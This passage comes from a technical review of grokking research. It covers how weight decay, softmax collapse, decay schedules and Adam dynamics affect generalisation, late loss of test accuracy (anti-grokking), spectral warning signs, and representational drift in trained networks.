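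In a network with L layers and no bias terms (constants added to each layer's output), multiplying all the weights by c can multiply the logits by c^L. The network can then lower its loss just by making its weights larger, without changing their direction, which Prieto and colleagues call "naïve loss minimization". After their networks had fitted the training data, the updates to the output layers had a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 with the direction of the weights.

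They also prevented this growth by removing the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. The networks then generalised without a long period of memorisation first, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. This is strong evidence that scaling up the logits contributes to the usual delay.

Weights grow in practice when there is no decay. The bracket network's weight norm ended more than twice as large without decay as with ω = 1. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that the weight norm rose continuously in student networks, which learn from another network, when they were trained with Adam on modular addition and subtraction without decay, although they still generalised.

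Scaling up the weights does not change the margin relative to their norm, but the part of the gradient that changes their direction can. Prieto and colleagues note that, according to an earlier proof, gradient descent keeps increasing this relative margin in networks with the scaling property above, even after they fit all the training data. This may slowly push a network towards the same redundant solution that weight decay does, since the largest relative margin can require every mode.

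Schiffman's model instead predicts that the margin stops changing completely when ω = 0, because both terms in its equation for the margin are multiplied by ω. The number of modes stayed stable for 57,300 steps without decay, so any remaining push towards redundancy must have been weak.

We can see why it might be weak from a simple calculation of our own. Once the lead is large, the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−lead). Under plain gradient descent, increasing the lead from 10 to 20 would take about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10. Adam avoids much of this slowdown by dividing by the gradient's typical size, but only until the gradients shrink to about ε.

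Larger weights may also slow internal change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) uses the term effective learning rate for how much a step changes the network relative to the size of its weights. It rises with the learning rate and falls as the weight norm grows. At the final norms in the bracket experiment, a step of the same length would change the direction of the weights about 2.6 times less in the copy without decay than in the copy with it. If Schiffman's networks behaved similarly, their cores may have stayed compact partly because each update changed the network less.

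### When rounding stops learning

Growing logits can eventually stop learning. Most training uses float32, a number format with 24 binary digits of precision. In this format, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged.

To compute the softmax, the software subtracts the highest logit from every logit, then adds up the exponentials. If the correct answer has the highest logit, it contributes e⁰ = 1. A wrong answer whose logit is 20 lower contributes about 0.000000002, which is lost to rounding. If this happens to every wrong answer, the sum is exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the correct answer's logit no longer receives a gradient. Prieto and colleagues named this softmax collapse.

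By our calculation, float32 discards a wrong answer once it trails by about 16. The threshold is about 7 in the less precise float16 format and 36 in the more precise float64.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, and measured the share of training examples affected by collapse at each epoch. When they trained on 40% of the pairs, collapse came before test accuracy had improved. With more data, the networks began to generalise but stalled when collapse set in. Collapse came later with float64 than with float32, as we would expect if rounding caused it.

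During collapse, wrong answers' logits can still receive tiny gradients even when the correct answer's gradient is zero. To test whether losing the correct answer's gradient is enough to stop learning, the researchers set it to zero by hand. Generalisation stopped in much the same way as during collapse.

Their experiments concern whether networks reach generalisation, but the same rounding could also occur afterwards. It would stop a network's internals from changing, so a core might stay compact without decay only because training has effectively stopped. This is less likely in Schiffman's networks, because dropout keeps disturbing the activations and can lower the correct answer's lead. Measuring the share of collapsed examples in both branches would show whether this is happening.

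### Five thousand steps of decay

The timing of weight decay can also determine whether a network learns a rule at all. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on inputs that each contain one of 16 keys and two of eight symbols. Each symbol stands for a fixed rearrangement of the keys, and the network must apply the first rearrangement and then the second.

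The network was trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols and tested on the other 19. It had seen every symbol in training, so it could answer the test questions if it had learned to combine the operations, but not if it had only memorised the training pairs. Ali calls accuracy on the new pairs out-of-distribution accuracy.

Each run lasted 20,000 steps. In some, decay acted only during a window of 5,000 steps, at four times the strength used in the runs with constant decay, so the total was the same:

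| When decay was on | Out-of-distribution accuracy (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.151 |
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 0.151 |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.931 |
| Steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.735 |
| Throughout | 0.912 |

Windows starting between steps 2,500 and 12,500 all gave results between 0.85 and 0.93. The result for steps 5,000 to 10,000 also shows that the networks could still use the rule after 10,000 steps without decay.

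It is less clear that weight decay stops working when it starts late. The paper's introduction gives the accuracy for the last window as about 0.15, which is chance, but the results section gives 0.735. The higher figure appears again in a second comparison, so it is probably the right one. If so, starting decay late makes it less effective but not useless.

Small changes to the start of the window had a large effect. Starting it at step 0 gave 0.151, step 100 gave 0.607 (with large differences between runs), and step 400 gave 0.928. Ali concludes that early decay has no effect because the network has not yet developed separate memorised and general solutions, so decay cannot favour one over the other.

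That explanation doesn't fit the failed window well. Ali's theory predicts no effect if decay ends before the critical period, which it places at roughly 200 to 500 steps into training. The failed window ran until step 5,000 and shared 4,600 steps with the successful window, which started at step 400. A simpler explanation is that strong decay in the first few hundred steps does harm. Constant decay also covers those steps, but at a quarter of the strength.

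The strength of decay in these experiments is also uncertain. The paper gives η = 0.003 and ω = 0.004 inside the window, so by its update formula, 5,000 steps would shrink the weights by only about 6%. Yet in longer tests of constant decay, ω = 0.003 lowered accuracy to 0.281, which would be surprising if decay were this weak. The code may have applied stronger decay than the formula implies, for instance by leaving out the learning rate.

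Ali found no such critical window on addition modulo 67. With the best constant decay, the model generalised at about step 700. When decay was applied only from 10% to 60% of the way through the run, the model generalised at about step 3,500. It eventually reached almost perfect accuracy under both schedules, so on this task delaying decay slowed generalisation but did not prevent it.

### Short pulses before generalisation

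Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, varied the timing of decay much more finely. They saved networks at many points after the networks had fitted the training data but before they generalised. From each point, they continued training with the weight decay ω raised or lowered for a fixed number of epochs, then restored it. They call this change a pulse. Each branch started with the same weights, optimiser averages and random-number state as the original run, so only the pulse differed.

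The study covered 70 original runs on three tasks: deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even, finding the parity of a few relevant bits among many, and modular addition. It included 239,260 branches, ten for each starting point.

Early pulses in weight decay changed when the networks generalised, but the effect did not consistently follow the size of the pulse. A larger increase in decay could speed up generalisation less than a smaller one, or even delay it. With later pulses, larger increases consistently made the networks generalise earlier, and larger decreases made them generalise later. In one run, this pattern appeared between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance and thousands of epochs before the network generalised.

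The overall size of the weights does not explain the shift. On the odd-or-even task, the weight norm in the original runs stayed within about 4% of its value when the network first fitted the training data, and changes in the norm barely correlated with the emergence of the order.

Lin and Wang also compared the networks produced after each pulse with those from the original run. They took both at 95% test accuracy, mixed their weights in varying proportions, and measured the test loss of each mixture. The mixtures often had much higher loss than either network after early pulses, but this gap almost disappeared after late pulses, even though late pulses still changed how soon the network generalised. Late changes to decay therefore seem to affect when a network reaches a solution more than which solution it reaches. However, two networks whose mixtures have low loss may still use different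 numbers of modes.

A longer increase can have a similar effect on timing. *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (2026) raised ω from 0.1 to 1 at epoch 3,049 in a transformer learning addition modulo 97. The transformer generalised 284 epochs later, while the same network with constant ω = 0.1 did not generalise within 4,000 epochs. We estimate that those 284 epochs are about 0.85 decay timescales at the higher strength, close to the median that Pracher and colleagues found.

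These timing experiments all concern how networks reach generalisation, and none measures how a schedule changes the internals of a network that has already generalised. Evidence that weight decay mattered before a certain point therefore doesn't show that it has no effect afterwards, and in modular addition it still affects the network.

### Annealing decay to keep the core compact

Schiffman proposes gradually lowering weight decay to zero (annealing it) shortly after a network has learned its task. The core is most compact just after generalisation, so this might preserve an "interpretability window" in which the computation is easier to study.

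The main support comes from the three networks whose cores stayed compact after Schiffman switched decay off abruptly. A gradual reduction would leave some decay acting after generalisation. With η = 0.001, lowering ω linearly from 1 to 0 over 6,000 steps would add 3 timescales. Schiffman's cores had grown little after 3.3 timescales at full strength, so annealing this quickly would probably preserve most of the compactness. Annealing over 60,000 steps would add 30 timescales and might still allow most of the growth.

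Ali's results support ending decay for a different reason. With plain gradient descent with momentum instead of AdamW, applying decay only in the middle of training gave an accuracy of 0.99, compared with 0.52 for constant decay with the same total. Four-layer transformers also did better with a middle window, at about 0.50 compared with 0.15. Part of this advantage may come from the stronger decay inside the window, but the results at least show that decay doesn't always need to continue to the end of training.

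Annealing could prevent the network from learning anything further, because larger weights make softmax collapse more likely. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) found that a network without decay later lost accuracy on new inputs, while the same set-up with a decay of ω = 0.01 stayed near its best accuracy. A small amount of decay might therefore be safer than none. At a learning rate of 0.001, ω = 0.01 has a timescale of 100,000 steps. If core growth depends on the number of timescales, the growth that took Schiffman's networks 18 timescales would take about 1.8 million steps.

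Choosing when to start annealing is also hard if a network is learning several things at once, because one skill may have generalised while another still needs decay to do so. None of Xu's bracket or SCAN networks generalised when trained without decay, but all of those trained with ω = 1 did.

The benefit may also be smaller than the difference in core size suggests, because a few leading directions could still carry out the task after Schiffman's cores had grown. Keeping the core compact helps most when researchers want to find every copy of a computation, for example to remove it. Annealing is useful when training has to continue, but researchers who only want to study the compact solution can save a copy of the network when it generalises.

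A proper test would start from copies of one network that had just generalised. Some would keep full decay, some would lose it abruptly, and others would have ω annealed to zero or to a small positive value. Another group would keep ω fixed but lower the learning rate, to show whether a compact core requires weaker decay or just slower training. The runs would need to last well past 18 timescales of the full-decay copies, and long enough to reveal any late loss of accuracy. A core could stay compact because the network had stopped learning, so researchers would also need to track the weight norm and the share of collapsed examples, and repeat the comparison without dropout.

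## When a generalising model later fails on new inputs

A network that has learned a rule can later lose much of its accuracy on new inputs, even though its training data stay the same and it still gets every training example right. This is called anti-grokking. In the one direct comparison, a small amount of weight decay prevented most of the drop in accuracy. But a few transformers with much stronger decay also failed on new inputs late in training, so more decay isn't always safer.

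### Four kinds of failure

Accuracy on new inputs can fall for several reasons:

| Failure | When test accuracy falls | Training data | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early overfitting | While the network is still fitting the training data | Unchanged | Rising |
| Ungrokking | After generalisation | Cut below a critical size | High |
| Optimiser instability | At any time, often briefly | Unchanged | Usually falls too |
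| Anti-grokking | Long after generalisation | Unchanged | Stays high |

An optimiser instability occurs when updates become so large that they move the weights away from a good solution. Training and test accuracy both tend to recover with further training, but a network could also recover its training accuracy without relearning the general rule. To tell an instability from anti-grokking, we need to know the training accuracy and train long enough to see whether test accuracy recovers.

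### Ungrokking on a smaller training set

Ungrokking has the clearest explanation. In *Explaining Grokking through Circuit Efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) compared the weight norm a network needs to memorise its training examples with the norm it needs to apply the rule. Memorising requires a larger norm as the training set grows, while the norm required for the rule stays the same. Suppose the rule requires 100 units of norm and memorising requires 0.1 units per example. The two are equal at 1,000 examples, so weight decay favours the rule on larger training sets and memorising on smaller ones.

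To test this, the researchers continued training transformers that had generalised on modular addition, using a subset of the original pairs. Test accuracy fell sharply when the subset was below a critical size. The strength of weight decay affected how quickly accuracy fell, but not its final level. This fits the theory, because doubling ω doubles both penalties and leaves the critical size at 1,000.

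The theory doesn't explain anti-grokking, because a training set large enough for weight decay to favour the rule remains large enough later. The theory also makes no prediction for a network without weight decay, as *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* points out.

### Late failure in three networks

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, first reported anti-grokking in a small image classifier with two hidden layers of 200 neurons and no weight decay. They trained it on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset for 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the images. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 0.5, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Guessing among ten digits would give 0.1, so the network had kept part of what it learned, although a later paper by the same researchers describes such falls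 as going "back to chance".

The later paper, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, adds a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The model's test accuracy averaged 0.97 while it generalised and 0.68 in the late phase, with 0.60 at the checkpoint the researchers examined most closely. Random guessing would give less than 0.01.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, then tested an eight-layer transformer built like GPT-2. It learned invented facts about 2,000 entities and had to combine pairs of those facts. For example, if A's teacher is B and B's employer is C, the employer of A's teacher is C. The network trained on all the single facts and some of the combinations. Its accuracy on unseen combinations rose and later fell substantially.

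| Network | Learning rate η | ω | Decay timescale in steps | Timescales covered | Late test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no decay | 0.0005 | 0 | none | 0 | About 0.5 |
| MNIST, with decay | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 200,000 | 50 | Slight fall, then a plateau |
| Modular addition | not stated | not stated | unknown | unknown | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| Combined facts | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 million | 0.15 | Substantial fall |

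The only direct evidence about weight decay comes from the two MNIST runs, where decay clearly helped. The network that combined facts failed despite having some decay, but that decay was so weak that it would shrink a weight by only 14% over 1.5 million steps, so the failure doesn't show that decay gives no protection. In the modular-addition network, the largest variance among the attention keys, the vectors that help determine where attention goes, grew by a factor of 43 to 94 between the best checkpoint and the failing one. Such growth would be surprising under strong decay, so this network probably had little or none.

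The MNIST set-up was also unusual because it used initial weights eight times their normal size and squared error instead of cross-entropy. Prakash and Martin report the same sequence of phases across several random seeds, but don't say how many.

### Counting Correlation Traps

Prakash and Martin propose a warning sign for anti-grokking that requires only the weights. They call it a Correlation Trap and find it in five steps:

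1. Take a layer's weight matrix W, with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M.
2. Shuffle all its entries into random positions.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N for the shuffled matrix. These are its squared singular values divided by N.
4. Fit the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the eigenvalues we would expect from a large matrix of independent random numbers.
5. Count the eigenvalues that lie beyond the upper edge of that distribution, allowing for small random fluctuations.

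If the entries have variance σ², the upper edge is

σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

For a 200 × 200 layer with σ = 1, the edge is at 4. An entry of size a guarantees an eigenvalue of at least a²/200, wherever the shuffle puts it. A single weight about 28 times the typical size is therefore enough to produce a trap. Prakash and Martin more often found traps produced by several large weights together.

The name is somewhat misleading because shuffling destroys any correlations between the entries. A trap shows that the weights have an unusual distribution of sizes, not that the network has learned a harmful pattern.

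Neither MNIST network had any traps before the late phase. By the end of training, the first layer averaged 7.5 traps without weight decay and 2 with it, while the second layer had one in both cases. In the modular-addition transformer, every weight matrix went from no traps to between three and seven. So the failing networks were in a different state from the one before generalisation, although both states combine perfect training accuracy with poor test accuracy.

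Traps may not add much to simpler measurements. Prakash and Martin repeated the MNIST experiment with a different weight scale to check whether the number of traps just follows the weight norm. The norm averaged 17.5 before generalisation, 16.8 while the network generalised and 27.6 in the late phase. Traps appeared only in the late phase, which was also the only phase in which the norm rose, so tracking the norm would have given much the same warning. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor moves the edge by the same proportion, so it cannot create a trap. The traps therefore show that some weights grew much more than others.

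Traps also don't seem to be a cause of the failure that can be removed on its own. When Prakash and Martin replaced individual traps with random vectors, most replacements lowered test accuracy further or barely changed it. The removed traps usually came back when training continued. In one MNIST example, the failing network classified almost all random noise as the digit 5, and replacing a first-layer trap weakened this bias. This shows that a trap can affect predictions, but not that removing traps restores the rule.

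### More frequencies without a working rule

The failing modular-addition transformer spread its embedding over more frequencies, as Schiffman's networks did under continued weight decay, but Schiffman's networks still solved the task. At its best checkpoint, the failing transformer had 89% of its embedding energy in three modes (k = 6, 16 and 49). After test accuracy fell to 0.60, those three modes were still the strongest, but their shares reported in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* add up to only 12%. If all 56 modes were equally strong, three would hold about 5%.

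The failing network still contained the rule. The researchers grouped the logits from all pairs of inputs by how far each candidate was from the correct answer, then averaged each group. The same three modes dominated this average, and the strongest had about 48 times as much power as before, or about seven times the amplitude. On average, the network therefore favoured the correct answer more strongly than it had when it worked.

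The model still got many pairs wrong, so its logits must also have contained large errors that varied from pair to pair and cancelled in the average. The extra frequencies in the embedding may carry those errors rather than redundant copies of the rule, so a wide spread of frequencies in the weights isn't enough to identify core growth. A simple test would be to keep only the three original modes in the logits, as Nanda and colleagues did for their network. If test accuracy recovered, that would mean the rule was still intact beneath the errors.

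### Attention heads align and then differentiate

In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) examined late training under much stronger weight decay. The main networks were four-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer, which separately compute how much to read from each position. The networks learned addition modulo 97 from half of the possible pairs, with a learning rate of 0.001 and no dropout.

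Verma found three ranges of weight decay (ω) with different outcomes. Below about ω = 0.016, most networks only memorised. Between 0.1 and 2, about 90% to 100% of networks generalised, and the typical time they took fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as decay increased. At ω = 10, all the attention heads had identical attention patterns and the networks failed to generalise. The lower boundary depends on the length of the run, because weak decay needs more steps to have the same effect. Model size also affected the outcome. At ω = 1, the smallest transformers generalised reliably, but the heads in those with 85 million weights had become identical by epoch 3,000.

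Verma measured the average cosine similarity between the heads' attention patterns. In a typical run at ω = 1, the similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time the network generalised. It later fell to about 0.88, mostly between epochs 1,000 and 3,000, while test accuracy stayed high. The range is narrow partly because each input has only three tokens, which limits how much attention patterns can differ. Still, the median of 50 runs showed the same rise and fall, which is good evidence that the heads keep changing after generalisation.

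The changes in the heads may not affect accuracy. Verma reset two of the eight heads in some networks near the point where the heads differed most. At ω = 0.05, this reduced the peak difference in how widely the heads spread their attention. At both decay strengths tested, all the reset networks still generalised, and their final test accuracy was unchanged.

### Twenty runs to epoch 20,000

One network at ω = 1 lost its accuracy after a long period of generalising. Its heads aligned, differentiated, aligned again and differentiated again. By epoch 20,000 their similarity was back near 0.99, and test accuracy had fallen to 0.46. Verma then counted how many of five networks at each decay strength still generalised at epoch 20,000:

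| ω | Runs that still generalised | Approximate decay timescales covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 400 |

The timescales are our estimates and assume that an epoch is one full pass through the data, or about ten steps. As in Xu's bracket experiment, runs with stronger decay also lasted for more timescales, so even a clear trend couldn't be attributed to the strength of decay rather than the total amount.

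Verma concludes that failures are concentrated at higher weight decay, but five runs per setting are too few to establish this. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if decay has no effect on the failure rate. For the two settings that differ most, where 5 of 5 and 3 of 5 runs did not fail, we calculate a two-sided p-value of about 0.44. Combining the three stronger settings, where 11 of 15 runs did not fail, and comparing them with the 5 of 5 gives a p-value of about 0.53.

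Five successes in five runs are also weak evidence that ω = 0.1 is safe. If 45% of such runs failed, five in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time. If the true success rates at the two settings were 100% and 60%, and the results matched them exactly, ten runs per setting would give a p-value of about 0.09, and fifteen would give about 0.02. Verma's experiment shows that networks with weight decay can lose generalisation, but not which strengths of weight decay make this more likely.

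### Heavy tails appear too early to warn of failure

Prakash and Martin proposed a second warning sign, based on the eigenvalues of the unshuffled weight matrices. In many trained layers, the number of eigenvalues near a large value λ falls off roughly as λ^(−α), so a smaller α means more very large eigenvalues. They consider α = 2 ideal and interpret lower values as overfitting. In the MNIST network without weight decay, the average α was 4.0 before generalisation, 2.9 at the best test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse.

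Verma found a different pattern in the network that fell to 0.46. The typical α was already 2.07 at the start of training, fell to 1.39 by epoch 500 as the network began to generalise, and stayed at or below about 1.5 afterwards. A warning threshold of α = 2 would have been triggered thousands of epochs before the failure, while the network was learning the rule. The detailed measurements come from one network, but a coarser check of three runs also found heavy tails appearing around the time of generalisation.

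Prakash and Martin's own modular-addition results are also evidence against using α as a general warning. The average α was 2.0 when the network generalised and rose to 3.9 when it failed, the opposite of the change on MNIST. But Verma did not report counts of Correlation Traps, so we can't tell from these results whether traps would have given a better warning.

Verma also tried to predict outcomes from measurements at epoch 1,000, including head similarity and weight norm. The best predictive model scored 0.80 on 50 new runs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was below the 0.85 that Verma had required in advance. Some of those runs never generalised, so the score does not measure how well we can predict late failure.

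### Whether decay protects or endangers generalisation

The two sets of experiments used very different amounts of decay, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the MNIST run where decay helped, it shrank each weight by 0.0005% per step. In Verma's runs to epoch 20,000, it shrank each weight by 0.01% to 0.2% per step, or 20 to 400 times as much. The MNIST network also used squared error and no attention, whereas Verma's transformers used cross-entropy and layer normalisation. Too little and too much decay could both be harmful, but nobody has tested the full range in one network.

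Strong weight decay doesn't always cause late failure. Nanda and colleagues' main network, trained at ω = 1, stayed stable for 26 decay timescales after cleanup, perhaps because its training had no noise from random batches.

There is a plausible reason for strong decay to make a network less stable. In a network with layer normalisation, what matters most is how far a step turns the weights. Suppose each gradient step has length s and is perpendicular to the weights, whose norm is R. The step adds s² to the squared norm, and decay removes about 2ηωR². By our calculation, these balance when

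s/R = √(2ηω)

At a learning rate of 0.001, each step then moves the weights by about 1.4% of their norm at ω = 0.1 and 4.5% at ω = 1. For the MNIST network with decay, the same formula gives 0.3%. These are rough estimates, because not every weight feeds into a normalisation and momentum makes successive steps similar. But they suggest a network with strong decay can keep making large relative changes to its weights long after it has learned the rule.

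### Slingshots and slow drift

Adam can also produce sudden instabilities late in training. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) described repeated cycles that they called slingshots. In each cycle, training is stable for a long time, then the norm of the last layer grows quickly and the training loss spikes before training settles again. They observed slingshots without weight decay, often around the time a network generalised.

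The formula for Adam suggests how a jump can happen. Adam divides the average gradient m by √v, where v is the average squared gradient. With the usual constants, m averages over about ten steps and v over about 1,000, so if gradients have been tiny for a long time and suddenly grow, m catches up much faster than v. We calculate that the first large gradient produces a step about three times the learning rate, and that the step size reaches about 6.6 times the learning rate after a dozen steps if the gradient stays large. If the gradient had been steady all along, the step size would equal the learning rate.

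An instability of this kind could explain why some of Verma's networks failed. The weight norms went through a cycle after epoch 10,000, and some networks that lost accuracy recovered before the end of the run. A network that counted as a failure at epoch 20,000 might therefore have recovered with more training. Training accuracy during the final fall would help to distinguish this instability from anti-grokking, in which training accuracy stays high.

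Slingshots explain the MNIST result less well. Test accuracy declined over millions of steps while training accuracy stayed perfect, which looks more like slow drift. Adam can cause drift because dividing by √v produces sizeable steps even when the gradients are very small. Without weight decay, nothing steadily undoes the changes from these steps, and a few weights can become very large. Softmax collapse can't be the cause because the network wasn't trained with cross-entropy.

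Restarting a failing network from a checkpoint just before its decline, with different optimiser settings, would help distinguish these explanations. A larger ε in Adam's denominator would limit the steps when gradients are tiny, so it should reduce both slingshots and drift. Lowering the learning rate η while raising the weight decay ω to keep ηω constant would make each gradient step smaller without changing how fast decay shrinks the weights. If the network still failed after the same number of steps, large gradient steps would be an unlikely cause.

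## What stays fixed while the internals drift

A trained network can be stable in four ways. Its answers are stable if the same inputs keep giving the same outputs. Its subspace is stable if the computation keeps using the same directions in activation space. Its operation is stable if it still does the same thing in those directions, such as rotating a point by a fixed angle each time the answer goes up by one. The network is stable for an outside user if a probe or intervention built for an earlier checkpoint still works.

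What a network does can stay the same while its internal representation changes. Schiffman's Markov networks performed the same operation in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and the bracket-counting networks stayed accurate under strong weight decay even though depth was harder to recover with a linear probe.

### An explanation that goes out of date

Suppose a network that adds modulo 53 uses three modes, k = 1, 4 and 14, when it first generalises. A researcher finds that each mode rotates with the answer, that the three together pick the right answer, and that removing them stops the network from adding correctly. Training then continues with weight decay until all 26 modes are active, and the researcher repeats the tests.

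We can calculate the results from the formula for a mode's score. For simplicity, every active mode has an amplitude of 1:

| Active modes | Test | Score of correct answer | Highest wrong score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No change | 3 | 1.79 | correct |
| 3 | Remove the three | 0 | 0 | chance |
| 26 | No change | 26 | −0.50 | correct |
| 26 | Keep only the three | 3 | 1.79 | correct |
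| 26 | Remove the three | 23 | 2.11 | correct |

Removing the three modes reduces the early network to chance accuracy, but the later network still gets every answer right. If we overwrite the three modes with their values for a different answer, the early network switches to that answer. The later network keeps its original answer because the other 23 modes outweigh the edit.

Most of the explanation is still true. The network still gives the same answers, and the three modes still rotate as the researcher described and are still enough to do the task on their own. But the subspace has grown from 6 dimensions to 52, so the claim that the network depends on those three modes is now false.

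The newer modes don't need to be strong for this to happen. If all 23 had an amplitude of 0.1, they would still give the right answer after we removed the original three, but the correct answer's lead would fall from 3.7 to 2.1. The effect would therefore show up in the margin and the loss, but not in the accuracy.

The example also assumes that the three modes stay in the same directions of the activations, but they could move as newer updates replace the old weights. The network would still perform the same operation, but a test that used the old directions could fail even if it kept them.

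### What redundancy protects against

Redundant modes make a network robust to losing a few of them, but not to damaging something they all share, such as the output matrix.

The clearest comparison comes from networks that aren't transformers. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. With the Adam optimiser, the first layer relied on the equivalent of about 154 neurons. Rescaling the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in that layer raised the number to about 254, and the networks learned the rotation scheme in both cases.

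| Test | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy as random deletions rise from 0 to 80% of neurons | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Same, deleting the neurons with the largest outgoing weights first | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, with accuracy above 0.9 | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 |

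The distributed network tolerated deletion better but was harder to prune and slower to adapt. A new network needed 1,410 epochs to learn subtraction, and starting from the distributed network was no faster. The concentrated network learned subtraction in 652 epochs, largely because it had spare neurons. Removing those neurons first increased the time to 1,204 epochs. A new network learned multiplication, which doesn't use the same frequencies, in 1,200 epochs, faster than either of the other two networks.

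These solutions differ because of the learning rule, not the length of training. The share of neurons in use changed by at most 0.05 after ordinary networks generalised, and both kinds of network kept their spread throughout 200,000 epochs. The measure also counts neurons rather than modes. The comparison therefore shows what spreading a computation over neurons can do, but it doesn't show that core growth makes a network more robust.

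Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, perturbed two-layer transformers that had generalised and found them very fragile. The networks had learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 together. Accuracy fell to about 1%, which is chance, when Xu multiplied the total change in the weights since the start of training by 0.95 or 1.05. It also fell to about 1% when Xu kept only the largest half of the change's entries, which held 99.3% of its squared size, or only 64 of its 128 singular directions in each weight matrix.

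These tests discard part of the change from the random starting weights, which partly restores those weights, whereas ordinary pruning sets small weights to zero. Xu's networks typically took at least eight decay timescales to generalise. By then, decay had erased almost all of the starting weights, so the tests put noise back into the network.

The result for a 5% change in scale is still surprising because, by our earlier rough estimate, a single training step at ω = 1 can move the weights by almost as much without destroying the rule. The direction of the change may matter, but the result needs replication.

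Xu also claims that extra parameters provide redundancy, but the evidence comes from deleting parts of the gradient during training. In one run, deleting 10% to 25% of the gradient outside the main directions of training prevented grokking, but deleting 50% did not. This suggests that a network can reach a solution by more than one route. It doesn't show that the finished solution contains spare copies, and Xu didn't compare networks soon after generalisation with the same networks much later.

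### System drift and model merging

In evolutionary genetics, system drift means that the wiring of a gene network changes over generations while the trait it produces stays the same. Two separated populations can end up with different wiring that works equally well. If they interbreed, their offspring may inherit a mixture that fails, which biologists call hybrid incompatibility.

Schiffman, who has also worked on system drift in genetics, suggests that the same problem affects model merging, which averages the weights of two trained networks. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn returns the input unchanged when the weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The average of those weights is (0, 0), which always returns zero.

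Networks trained from different random starts can perform the same computation in nearly perpendicular cores, so averaging their weights may fail in the same way. Schiffman proposed aligning the cores before averaging, and using them to predict which networks will merge well, but tested neither idea.

The analogy fits networks that once shared the same weights better than networks trained from different random starts. A shared history does seem to help, since Lin and Wang could usually mix networks without a large rise in loss when they differed only by a late pulse of weight decay. Repeating this with copies trained for many decay timescales after generalising would show whether core growth eventually makes them incompatible.

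### Drift from decay and drift from noise

Weight decay pushes a network towards smaller weights. Gradient noise can also move it among equally good solutions, but in no particular direction. Both can cause what neuroscientists call representational drift, which *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines as a lasting change in how a network represents a task without a change in performance.

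The main theory of noise-driven drift comes from *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023). It uses a linear network trained to reproduce its input. Rotating the hidden activations and adjusting the next layer to match leaves the output unchanged, so the best solutions form a continuous surface, much like the zero-loss manifold. Training on one random example at a time keeps changing the weights, so the network drifts randomly along this surface.

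In this model, the noise depends on a penalty on squared weights. Without the penalty, the network would reproduce every input exactly, and no example would push the weights. The penalty makes the output slightly too small. Suppose the input is a single number x whose square averages 1, and the penalty has strength 0.01. The network then settles at an output of 0.99x. An example with x = 2 pushes each weight up three times as far as an example with x = 0 pushes it down. Across all examples, the pushes cancel on average, but they don't cancel at every step.

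Switching weight decay off would therefore stop both kinds of drift in this model, so comparing training with and without decay cannot always separate them. A better test would be to continue training several copies of one network with the same decay but different batch orders. Drift from decay should change the copies in similar ways, while drift from noise should make them diverge.

Noise-driven drift of this kind cannot explain core growth on its own, because core growth adds dimensions. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov show that, to a first approximation, the drift rotates the representations within a fixed subspace, so the number of dimensions stays the same. Real transformers are nonlinear and may behave differently.

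Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measured drift in OpenCoder-1.5B, a transformer language model for code, over two trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate. For each of 169 Python constructs, such as the for loop, Wilam identified the 5% of MLP neurons that responded most to it. Late in training, about 30% of each group was replaced over 20,000 to 30,000 further steps, beyond the change that measurement noise could explain, and no group stopped changing.

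The model's answers were much more stable. Where Python's grammar forces the next token, as with the colon that ends the first line of a for loop, the typical loss levelled off within the first 4% of training. At the end of training, removing the current group of neurons raised this loss by 0.40 more than removing random ones did. Removing the group from the 4% point raised it by only 0.14 more, a difference Wilam could not distinguish from zero.

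This failed in OpenCoder because only 14% of the old group was still in the current one, so different neurons were performing most of the computation. In the worked case, the removal failed because the old modes still worked but had backups.

Random wandering explains only part of this. The theory predicts steady drift at a constant learning rate and slower drift for inputs the model sees more often, but Wilam found that drift slowed and that input frequency made no difference. Neurons that left a group also returned about three times as often as comparable neurons. This is consistent with a model that moves among equivalent solutions using a lasting pool of neurons.

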